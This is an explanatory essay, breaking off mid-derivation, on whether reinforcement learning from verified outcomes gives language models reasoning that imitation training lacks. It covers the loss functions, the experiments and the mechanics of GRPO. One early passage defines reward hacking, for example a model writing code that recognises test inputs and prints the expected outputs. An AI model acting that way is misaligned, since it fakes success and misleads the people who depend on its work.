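# Whether reinforcement learning on outcomes can supply the reasoning that imitation-trained language models lack

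## The claim that imitation gives knowledge and outcomes give reasoning

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens so far. It writes a passage by repeating this prediction. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This is a form of imitation, because a good prediction is a good guess at what a person would have written. Many developers then give the model problems and reward the attempts that succeed. A common claim is that imitation supplies common-sense knowledge of the world and that rewarding results supplies the ability to reason.

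Large investments depend on whether this is right. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Text prediction falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, rise from 5% to 55%. These figures come from outside the two companies, and those for the later quarters are the least certain. But if rewarding results only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the gains from this kind of spending should be limited by what the model learned from text prediction.

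### The order of training

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a paper on how early reinforcement learning can usefully begin, gives the standard sequence as text prediction, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Text prediction alone yields a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further imitation on a smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as well-written answers to questions. Both stages usually minimise the same quantity,

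$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token that really came next and $\pi$ is the model's *policy*, the probability distribution over outputs that it defines for each prompt. Training on this quantity makes the supplied text more probable, whatever that text happens to be. *Imitation* covers both stages.

*Outcome training* is reinforcement learning that rewards the result of the model's own attempt and ignores whether the attempt resembles a demonstration. The model samples a complete attempt, called a *rollout*. The rollout usually contains a *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. A *verifier*, which is a program or rule such as an answer match or a set of code tests, checks whether the attempt succeeded, and the training algorithm then makes successful rollouts more probable. The quantity to maximise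 is the average reward $r$ over the model's own attempts $y$ at a problem $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Much of the claim's appeal comes from comparing these two expressions, since the one for imitation has no term for success and the one for outcome training has no term for sounding like a person. Developers often add a penalty to outcome training, however, for straying too far from the starting model. Outcome training also has a characteristic failure, *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

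In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the researcher Jason Wei writes that imitation is useful for getting a model to a pass rate above zero, and that after that the model does best to learn from its own attempts. A pass rate above zero is close to a logical requirement for the second stage, because a model that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from.

Real training pipelines are more complicated than this, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces how they changed. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. (That method is related to outcome training in the sense used here, but it rewards predicted approval instead of checking the result.) Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million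 demonstrations, about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with a verifier on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale outcome training central in 2025, and by 2026 several laboratories were training a set of specialist models and merging them into one.

Tülu 3's demonstrations came largely from other language models. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*, and in the experiments on reasoning those outputs are usually reasoning traces. A model can acquire by imitation an ability that another model acquired through outcome training, and nobody can tell from the finished model which stage produced it. The useful evidence comes from comparing a model before and after a single stage. That evidence is still incomplete, because researchers have largely studied reinforcement learning in isolation from the text prediction before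 it, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

### What counts as knowledge and what counts as reasoning

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a workable definition of common sense in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview with Patel. He described it as the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without having to experience the mistake first. In his example, a sign warns of a slippery floor, and anyone can say what is likely to happen to a person who walks across. Language models can now say it too, though Levine added that they do not give expert behaviour. *Common-sense knowledge* is then the general information about the world that supports such guesses.

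In this section, *reasoning* means reaching a correct result through intermediate steps, on a problem whose answer the model has not stored. This definition is behavioural and does not require that the model understand anything or that the process resemble human thought.

Whether the claim is true depends heavily on these choices. The slippery floor example already involves a small inference, from the sign to the wet surface to the fall. If any inference counts as reasoning, then base models reason, and the claim is false without any experiment. On the definition above, a person who learned long division from a textbook and applies it to two new numbers has reasoned, and so has a base model that does the same, even though it learned the method by imitation. A critic could coherently require the method to be new as well, but very little human reasoning would meet that standard.

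Outcome training can also make a model more reliable without giving it new reasoning. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. Its *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.02. Its *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, is $1-(1-0.02)^k$ if the attempts are independent, or about 87% for 100 attempts. Now suppose outcome training raises pass@1 to 60%. This is a large improvement for users and on tests that allow a single attempt, but the base model could already produce the solution, and training may only have made it more likely. Such a gain is called *sharpening*. *New reasoning* is a stronger result, meaning solutions or skills that the base model could not produce in any practical number of attempts.

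The number of attempts that counts as practical is a judgement. A base model that would need ten million attempts has the solution in some sense, but so does a machine that types at random for long enough. Studies set different limits, which explains some of their disagreement. It is also hard to check that the model had not stored the answer, because outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training text.

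### Four theses in one claim

The common claim runs together four theses that can be true or false separately:

1. Imitation supplies common-sense knowledge.
2. Imitation alone leaves a gap in reasoning.
3. Outcome training fills that gap by producing new reasoning, and does more than sharpen what the model could already do.
4. Outcome training would do the same for open-ended objectives.

People who disagree about the slogan often disagree about only one of these. For instance, someone can consistently hold that base models reason badly and that outcome training makes them much better, while denying that it produces anything new. They would accept "reasoning comes from outcome training" as a description of what users see but reject it as an account of where the ability came from. Some researchers would change the first stage instead. In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue for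 reward-based training from the start because they think current models mix up knowledge and reasoning.

The word "alone" in the second thesis needs care, because imitating raw human text is different from imitating a large set of worked solutions chosen for being correct and complete. If fine-tuning on such solutions closed the gap, imitation would have been sufficient, at least once somebody had the solutions.

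A general reason to expect some gap predates language models. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes how a researcher, Ross, trained a neural network to copy his own play in a kart-racing game. The network drove correctly for a few seconds, then drifted to the side of the track and fell off. Ross was a good player, so his recordings contained little about what to do near the edge, and each small error took the network further from anything he had demonstrated. A learner that has mostly seen polished solutions has the same weakness in long calculations. But a model trained on enough varied text might still learn to recover from its errors.

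In the fourth and last thesis, an *open-ended objective* is a goal with no fixed answer key, such as winning a game, finishing a project or making a discovery. The literature also uses "open-ended" to describe an endless supply of new tasks, as when an agent keeps setting itself fresh goals. Some objectives without an answer key can still be checked. The rules of chess determine who won, although no list of correct moves exists, but no comparable rule determines whether a research project was worth doing. The fourth thesis therefore covers cases of very unequal difficulty, and success at chess would provide little evidence about research.

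### Where the claim comes from

Silver, Singh and colleagues, prominent advocates of reinforcement learning, did not divide the credit between imitation and outcomes. They proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that every ability people count as part of intelligence serves the single goal of getting as much reward as possible from the environment. In their example, a squirrel that needs to keep hunger down must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who would steal them. Perception, memory and social intelligence therefore all arise in pursuit of one goal, without being rewarded separately. *Reward is enough* suggests thinking of common sense and reasoning in the same way. It also suggests that reward could produce imitation, since an agent may benefit from watching others.

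Some remarks about imitation in "Reward is Enough" anticipate the second thesis. The paper acknowledges that predicting text has been very successful, but argues that it might not suffice for language in full, because speakers use words to bring about effects and because new situations can arise that no collection of text covers. It also argues that learning from a fixed body of data may be enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The paper suggests that reward could express fuzzy goals, such as "I'll know it when I see it", if people supplied the feedback. This is relevant to open-ended objectives, but it leaves open how well a model learns from such feedback.

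The evidence for so large a hypothesis was thin, consisting mainly of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and robots that had learned to grasp objects. The original paper gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A reply, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and complained that the original paper repeated it instead of supporting it. The complaint has force, because whenever an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can say that the environment was too poor or the learner too weak. The hypothesis also concerns what reward could do in a rich enough world, whereas the question here is what reward adds to a model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

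*Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) argued that reinforcement learning could train models to "understand, reason, and generalize", because an agent able to control its environment in many goal-directed ways would need a causal, generalisable understanding of it. Reward would therefore supply understanding, and even a degree of common sense, as well as reasoning. But people had to write each reward by hand, and the usual algorithms learned from live experience, which is slow to collect. Levine suggested replacing handwritten rewards by having agents learn to reach any outcome they infer to be possible. A household robot, for example, could imagine outcomes when idle and practise producing them. To avoid relying on live experience, he suggested offline reinforcement learning, which uses previously recorded data.

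By 2022, researchers were starting to credit imitation and outcomes with different abilities. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov, Levine and colleagues, 2022) starts by observing that language models "distill broad knowledge" from text but can be inconsistent at completing the tasks users specify.

A clear early statement of this claim is Levine's post *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, published on his blog, *Learning and Control*, on 4 December 2022. It appeared shortly after ChatGPT and almost two years before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length. Levine argued that a language model is a model of people, or more literally of "the buttons that human beings press on keyboards". The training objective therefore doesn't reward success at a task. Given a mathematics problem, the model is more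 likely to produce the right answer than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often. Training encourages it to make the answer look human just as much as to make it correct, and Levine compared it to an architect too absorbed in the style of the columns to check whether the building will stand.

He thought such models were still useful, because a goal-seeking system that deals with humans needs to predict their behaviour. In his proposal, the language model supplies the understanding of people, and reinforcement learning supplies "goal-directedness and intentionality". He distinguished this use of reinforcement learning from the preference training behind ChatGPT, which in his view produced compelling answers but hardly ever a clarifying question. Training a tutoring model on the student's eventual exam result would reward clarifying questions that improved that result.

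This correctly describes the objective, but how much it implies about ability is less clear. If the text contains many correct solutions, a model may have to work out some of the steps to predict them well, even if nobody rewards it for being right. Levine allowed that correct calculus answers might be more likely than incorrect ones. His argument gives a reason to expect a text predictor to reason unreliably, but it does not show that the predictor doesn't reason at all.

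His proposal also differs from later outcome training because it would learn from recorded human conversations, and he hoped it would improve on them by combining different people's skills. For example, one technical-support expert might be good at calming angry customers and another at fixing display drivers. An algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each move could learn from both how to handle an angry customer with a driver problem, even if neither expert had ever done so. Copying the experts would not guarantee this. Whether such a combination counts as new reasoning depends on whether the starting model could already have produced it by chance.

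In one of the experiments behind the post, an agent asks questions to work out which picture its partner has in mind. Levine and his colleagues trained three versions on the same dialogues. One earned reward for questions that led to the right picture, another also lost reward for questions that drew a yes or a no, and the third lost reward for any uninformative reply, including "I don't know". Because the data are the same, the setup isolates the effect of the reward, but it tests the agent's choice of questions and very little of its reasoning. Levine said that the tasks were not especially challenging and that it was unclear how much text prediction would reduce the experience reinforcement learning needs.

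Levine keeps the division in the abstract of a later conference talk, *Data-Driven Control*, but changes what falls on each side. He now counts solving mathematics problems among the achievements of data-driven methods. He finds these methods lacking in planning for long-term goals, reasoning optimally about trade-offs and optimising well-defined objectives over long periods, and he looks to reinforcement learning for all three.

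## What a model learns by predicting text

The argument that imitation-trained models lack reasoning starts from the *next-token loss*, which imitation training minimises. This loss is the average over the text's tokens of a penalty, $-\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, which is small if the model gave the token a high probability.

Suppose the text contains "17 × 24 = 408", and treat 408 as one token. With natural logarithms:

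- if the model gave 408 a probability of 0.50, the penalty is −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69;
- if the model gave 408 a probability of 0.01, the penalty is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61.

Learning to multiply would therefore reduce the loss on this token by about 3.9. But the loss gives 408 no more weight than any other token. In a 100-token passage, the model could reduce the total loss almost as much by making each of the other 99 tokens 4% more probable, through slightly better guesses about spelling, phrasing and tone.

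To minimise this quantity over a huge body of text, a model needs to store many kinds of information. It needs facts to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and regularities about the world to predict what happens to someone who steps on a wet floor. It also needs the patterns people follow when they argue. A mathematician who writes "suppose, for contradiction" usually goes on to reach a contradiction, and an essayist who mentions critics usually goes on to answer them. A model can predict these moves well without checking whether the argument is valid, so this training can easily produce a model that writes fluent proofs with a false step in the middle.

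The loss can even penalise a model for being right more often than the people whose text it predicts. To put numbers on Levine's complaint about the objective, suppose 70% of the people who answer a certain question get it right and 30% make the same mistake. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to the two answers has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that assigns 0.99 to the correct answer and 0.01 to the mistake has an average penalty of 1.39.

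### Results without the work behind them

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls books, articles and web pages *passive data* because they usually record people's conclusions but not how they reached them. A page may give a mathematics problem and its answer but skip the algebra in between.

A model can then lower its loss by learning surface correlations. In their example, a model trained on 5+3=8, 2+1=3 and 4+7=11 may learn only that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, which is true of all three but has nothing to do with addition. They expect a model to have a better chance of learning to multiply from text that spells out the procedure, such as 3×4 = 4+(4+4) = 12. They also cite earlier findings that many models, when told to write Python with lists numbered from 1, still number them from 0 as Python normally does.

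The shortcut in the addition example removes only part of the loss. The model still has to predict the digits after the equals sign, and if the text contains sums of many different large numbers, memorising them soon stops helping. After that, only a procedure close to addition lowers the loss further. Han and colleagues ran three experiments that bear on whether training finds such a procedure.

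In one of them, they gave models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, Brainf\*\*k (BF) and Befunge. BF has only eight commands, so a program prints a letter by raising a memory cell to that letter's numerical code and outputting it. Befunge programs run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained the rules of the language in full and gave worked examples, so the models did not have to remember the language. The table shows the percentage of correct programs.

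| Model | BF: print two letters (10 examples) | BF: copy five characters | BF: sort five elements | Befunge: print two letters (1 example) | Befunge: print two letters (10 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 100 |
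| o1 | 65 | 95 | 1 | 70 | 93 |

OpenAI's o1 was the only one of the six models with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Han and colleagues think this probably explains its lead in BF. The Befunge results weaken that explanation. With one example, Llama 3.1 70B printed the right letters more often than o1 did, and GPT-4o matched or beat o1 at every number of examples. All six models failed almost completely when asked for Befunge programs that compute Fibonacci numbers or factorials, though the test had only one Fibonacci problem and 15 factorial problems. The models, all now old, also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of outcome training. It does show that competence in Python transferred badly to unfamiliar rules, with or without outcome training.

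The second experiment used Go on a 9×9 board, where the researchers could control the whole history of training. One network imitated 80,824 recorded professional games and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned from self-play alone. The self-play network won every game against a network that had only imitated. Against networks that had imitated and then trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy, it won 66% of games when the penalty coefficient was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

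Han and colleagues conclude that imitation can trap a model in a mediocre strategy, but their results show at least as clearly that the penalty traps it. They accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both routes could reach the same best strategy. They defend the penalty by arguing that language models without it tend to drift into gibberish that still earns reward. Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch, since one player must win even when both play at random.

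The third experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about which vector is perpendicular to a given one. Before any further training, the model answered 89% of 100 test questions correctly. Outcome training raised this to 93%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs before outcome training, it got every training question right but only 80% of the test questions.

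The drop from 89% to 80% fits their account, because the fine-tuned model had learned to state the answer directly and no longer wrote out the steps that outcome training could have reinforced. But they fine-tuned on only 100 examples, passing over them 100 times, which makes memorisation likely. The demonstrations also gave answers without working, so the experiment shows the harm of imitating bare answers but does not test what happens when a model imitates complete solutions. A rise of four questions in a hundred is too small to be strong evidence, and the starting model was not strictly a base model, because its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

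Han and colleagues propose training on rewards from the start, but accept that this is infeasible in ordinary language, where a model chooses among roughly 40,000 tokens at each step and random choices almost never produce a solution. They would instead start with synthetic games that use few symbols, make the games gradually harder, and then move the middle layers of the trained network into a language model. A separate memory would hold factual knowledge, and the reasoning network would see only a little of it at a time, which should leave fewer accidental correlations to learn.

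Han and colleagues do not build this system. The main evidence that its reasoning would transfer to language is indirect. Developers already find it useful to train on computer code before ordinary text, and a network with random middle layers can learn modular arithmetic when researchers train only its outer layers. Han and colleagues also raise a deeper objection. Someone choosing a cup for very hot coffee may be remembering what people usually do or inferring what will happen, and it is unclear whether the two can be separated at all. They reply that it is fine for an agent to store the results of past reasoning as knowledge, as long as it can also reason without relying on stored correlations.

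### Errors that compound

Another argument concerns length. If a solution needs 50 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes are independent, then a model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes the solution with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets all 50 steps right with probability $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$. A small difference in accuracy per step hardly affects a short answer but greatly changes the chance that a long one is correct.

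This calculation is too pessimistic because it allows no corrections. A model that makes mistakes at 5% of steps but corrects four in five of them has an effective accuracy of 0.99 per step. The calculation also ignores that one mistake can make later ones more likely, which makes it too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

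Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert would reach. Over $T$ steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most about $T\epsilon$. Once off the path, the learner may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and may make a mistake at every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 25 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if errors did not lead to further errors. Some problems are this bad, so no better bound holds in general.

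Their remedy, a method called DAgger, uses no reward. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner trains on these labels together with the old ones. If the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total error then grows only in proportion to $T$. So the compounding argument shows that a learner needs experience of its *own* mistakes, which it can get either from outcome training or from practice with an expert who labels the correct actions.

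Even the quadratic growth depends on how the learner trains. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the loss that language models use. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with task length if the total reward at stake stays fixed and the family of possible policies is not too complex and includes the expert's own. When they trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the performance gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the tasks became longer. Small experiments on generating text gave a similar but less clear result.

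The condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy is hard to meet. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where it fails and the best available model only approximates the expert. Next-token prediction then does worse than that best model by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence, and any objective of the same general kind must do worse by a factor at least proportional to length. Long human reasoning seems closer to this case, because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas the human author may have spent an afternoon deciding on the next line.

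### Why prediction can require reasoning

If a passage is the product of reasoning, predicting it well may also require reasoning, possibly more than the author did. Yudkowsky (2023) made this argument about OpenAI's GPT models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. If a web page lists the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, its writer only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is much harder. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper can look at their data, while a predictor has to anticipate what they found.

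He applied the same reasoning to human error. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires understanding both the subject and the person. The objective can therefore reward abilities beyond those of humans.

This means we cannot infer that a model is unable to reason, or to reason better than people, just because it was trained to imitate them. It does not establish that any actual model reasons. Yudkowsky remarked that GPT obviously will not factor large numbers, however much doing so would lower its loss. One reader replied that the post supports a conclusion about the training task, but its title makes a claim about what the finished models are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends a related distinction. It argues that humans are predictors of the next sensation at the same level that language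 models are next-token predictors, and few people conclude from this that humans cannot think.

Yudkowsky also noted that a model trained to predict text has to produce on the fly what people wrote over hours or days. He meant this to show how hard the task is, but it is also a reason to expect models to fail at it. A model that must answer at once is limited to the computation its layers can do. It can do much more if it first writes out intermediate steps, but text that omits the working rarely shows it how to use them.

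### Better than the people it copies

Chess provided an early test of whether a model trained only to imitate can outperform the players it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in transcripts of online games. They trained each network only on games between players below a certain rating. The transcripts included the moves and the final result, but not the board or the rules. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

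The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output more often than it would by sampling in proportion to its probabilities. In the earlier example, where 70% of people answer correctly, a model that samples in proportion is right 70% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it is right every time. The low temperature works as a majority vote among the people in the data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator without this adjustment can never beat the best of its sources. Most of the improvement in the chess games came from a small share of positions.

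But a majority vote helps only where the most common answer is right. If 30% of people had the correct answer and 70% shared a mistake, lowering the temperature would make the model wrong every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. The experiment thus shows imitation removing scattered errors, with no sign that it found ideas none of the players had.

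### How probable good answers become

A model can be useful for later training even if its most probable answer is wrong, as long as a good answer is probable enough to turn up among many attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this idea precise. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of answers in the training data and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. For a number of attempts $N$, they define

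$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

This is the share of answers in the data that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than they appear there, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose a correct answer appears 10% of the time in the data and the model produces it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 100, so the answer counts as missed at $N = 50$ but covered at $N = 200$.

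Their main theorem shows that the coverage of the model that minimises next-token loss improves as the amount of data grows, without an explicit penalty for longer answers. The guarantee can be stronger at larger $N$. Because the loss is logarithmic, every training answer that a model makes $N$ times too rare adds at least $\log N$ to its loss compared with the true distribution. A model that misses many answers would have to offset this extra loss elsewhere, and the proof shows that it cannot offset enough. However, the total gap between the model and the data can grow in proportion to length, so the usual measure of prediction quality may look poor for long answers even when coverage is good.

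In experiments on paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that the distance between model and data fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage better predicted whether at least one of many attempts would succeed. Longer training on prediction therefore does not necessarily give a better starting point for outcome training. Chen and colleagues also proved that the simplest training algorithm, with one pass through the data, can give poor coverage on long sequences, and that rescaling its updates removes the problem.

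Chen and colleagues openly state the large assumption behind this result, which is that the data already contain good answers reasonably often. The result explains how imitation preserves good reasoning in the text, but text that records only final results may contain little reasoning to preserve. Coverage is also a modest achievement, since a model may count as covering the right answer even if it gives that answer only once in a thousand attempts.

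### How base models perform before outcome training

In a chess study, Shen and colleagues measured what prediction alone achieves when the training data are known. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They tested the models on puzzles whose positions did not occur in the training games, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the solution.

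At every size, the base models solved more puzzles as they trained on more games, both on a single attempt and in the best of 16. For a fixed amount of computing power, the balance between model size and data that gave the best predictions of human moves was also close to the best for solving puzzles. So better imitation improved problem-solving as a by-product. However, these models wrote no intermediate analysis, and some of the gain may come from quickly recognizing familiar patterns. The reported scores also leave out the hardest of the five grades of puzzle, which remained almost unsolved even in later stages of training.

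Language models without o1's training had similarly uneven results in the programming tests of Han and colleagues. They did well at printing letters in Befunge but rarely succeeded at programs that needed a loop and a running total. These were not raw base models, but their results are hard to reconcile with the view that prediction teaches no method at all, or with the view that it teaches methods that carry over to any new setting.

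Imitation alone has also become harder to define for current models. Training text now includes many reasoning traces written by other models, some posted online by chatbot users and others added deliberately by developers. A reply under Yudkowsky's post remarked that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question, given how much synthetic data and other training developers were using. Pretraining a recent base model may therefore be partly distillation from models that had outcome training. If such a model reasons well before it receives any reward, this shows that imitation can transmit reasoning, but not that human text was enough to produce it.

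## How training on outcomes changes a model

A model trained on text may solve a given problem in one attempt out of ten, or one out of a thousand. Outcome training uses these attempts to update the model. The dominant algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and DeepSeek later used to train DeepSeek-R1.

### One training step

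A step of GRPO runs in this order:

1. The training program picks a problem $x$.
2. The model writes a group of $G$ separate rollouts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. They differ because the model samples each token at random from its policy.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the group as a whole.
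5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its policy. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

In one task in *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), the model must find the path with the smallest sum across a grid of numbers. The verifier is a short program that computes the smallest sum itself and compares it with the model's final answer, ignoring the reasoning trace.

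The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO reinforces correct rollouts most strongly when they are rare for the model. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in general, when $m$ of $K$ rollouts succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{m/(K-m)}$. A single success among 8 would therefore get +2.65, while each of 7 successes would get only +0.38.

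Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the weight update to a product of two things, a score for how good the output was and the direction that makes it more probable. For a group, with $\theta$ standing for the weights, this gives

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Imitation and reinforcement learning use the same gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, but imitation gives every supplied text a positive weight. Reinforcing a correct rollout is therefore the same operation as fine-tuning on it. Reinforcement learning differs in that the model writes the text itself and its failures push the parameters in the opposite direction.

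The full GRPO objective adds two restraints. The algorithm maximises the average over problems of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of token $t$'s probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping stops the objective from improving once this ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction, which limits how far one lucky group can shift the policy. The last term penalizes divergence from a reference policy, usually the starting model. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needed a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's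 average reward.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and discourages the sound steps in a wrong one. Over many rollouts this partly averages out, because sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But a rollout can also reach the right answer by guessing. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested this by sampling new continuations of rollouts that a nearly perfect mathematics verifier had marked. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, the average success rate of the continuations was as low as 74%. Some continuations of incorrect rollouts reached the right answer.

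Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the average reward equals the average chance of success in a single attempt, known as pass@1. Training on this reward therefore optimizes for pass@1, and the reward does not encourage the model to keep several different solutions available.

### Problems the model never solves

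If every rollout in a group fails, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the reward then contributes nothing to the update, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when every rollout succeeds.

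Rare successes are nearly as bad. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 contains a success with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6% of the time, so training would go through about 63 groups on average before it found one. For a success rate $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, a formula that *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to explain why hard questions give so little signal. The chance is highest at $p = 0.5$ and close to $Gp$ when $p$ is very small. *DRIFT* (2026) derives a working range from the same formula: between success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83% of groups contain both.

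Long tasks easily fall outside this range because errors compound. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a chain of $H$ steps with a probability $\varepsilon$ of acting correctly at each, so the success rate is $\varepsilon^H$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the success rate is about 0.001 for ten steps, as in the example above. For twenty steps it is about one in a million, and the first success would take about 65,000 groups of 16 on average.

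Failed attempts may contain plenty of information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts at a problem for which the model could run code. Four attempts used up their budget of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out of tokens after one failed call. The other three kept running code until they reached the limit on turns, and settled on a flawed algorithm. A human teacher could tell from these attempts what to correct, but the verifier only gives each one a score of zero.

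*What Broke & Why* (2026) is a practitioners' account of a whole run that failed in this way. The task was far beyond the starting model and every group failed from the first step, but the team let the run continue for 156 steps. It advises stopping after the first few steps if no group contains both a success and a failure. It also concludes more generally that reinforcement learning cannot teach from scratch and can only amplify what a model already does sometimes.

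### The best policy under a penalty

A mathematical result seems to support that lesson. Take a single problem, and let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $q$ any other policy. The aim is to choose $q$ to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving $\pi_0$:

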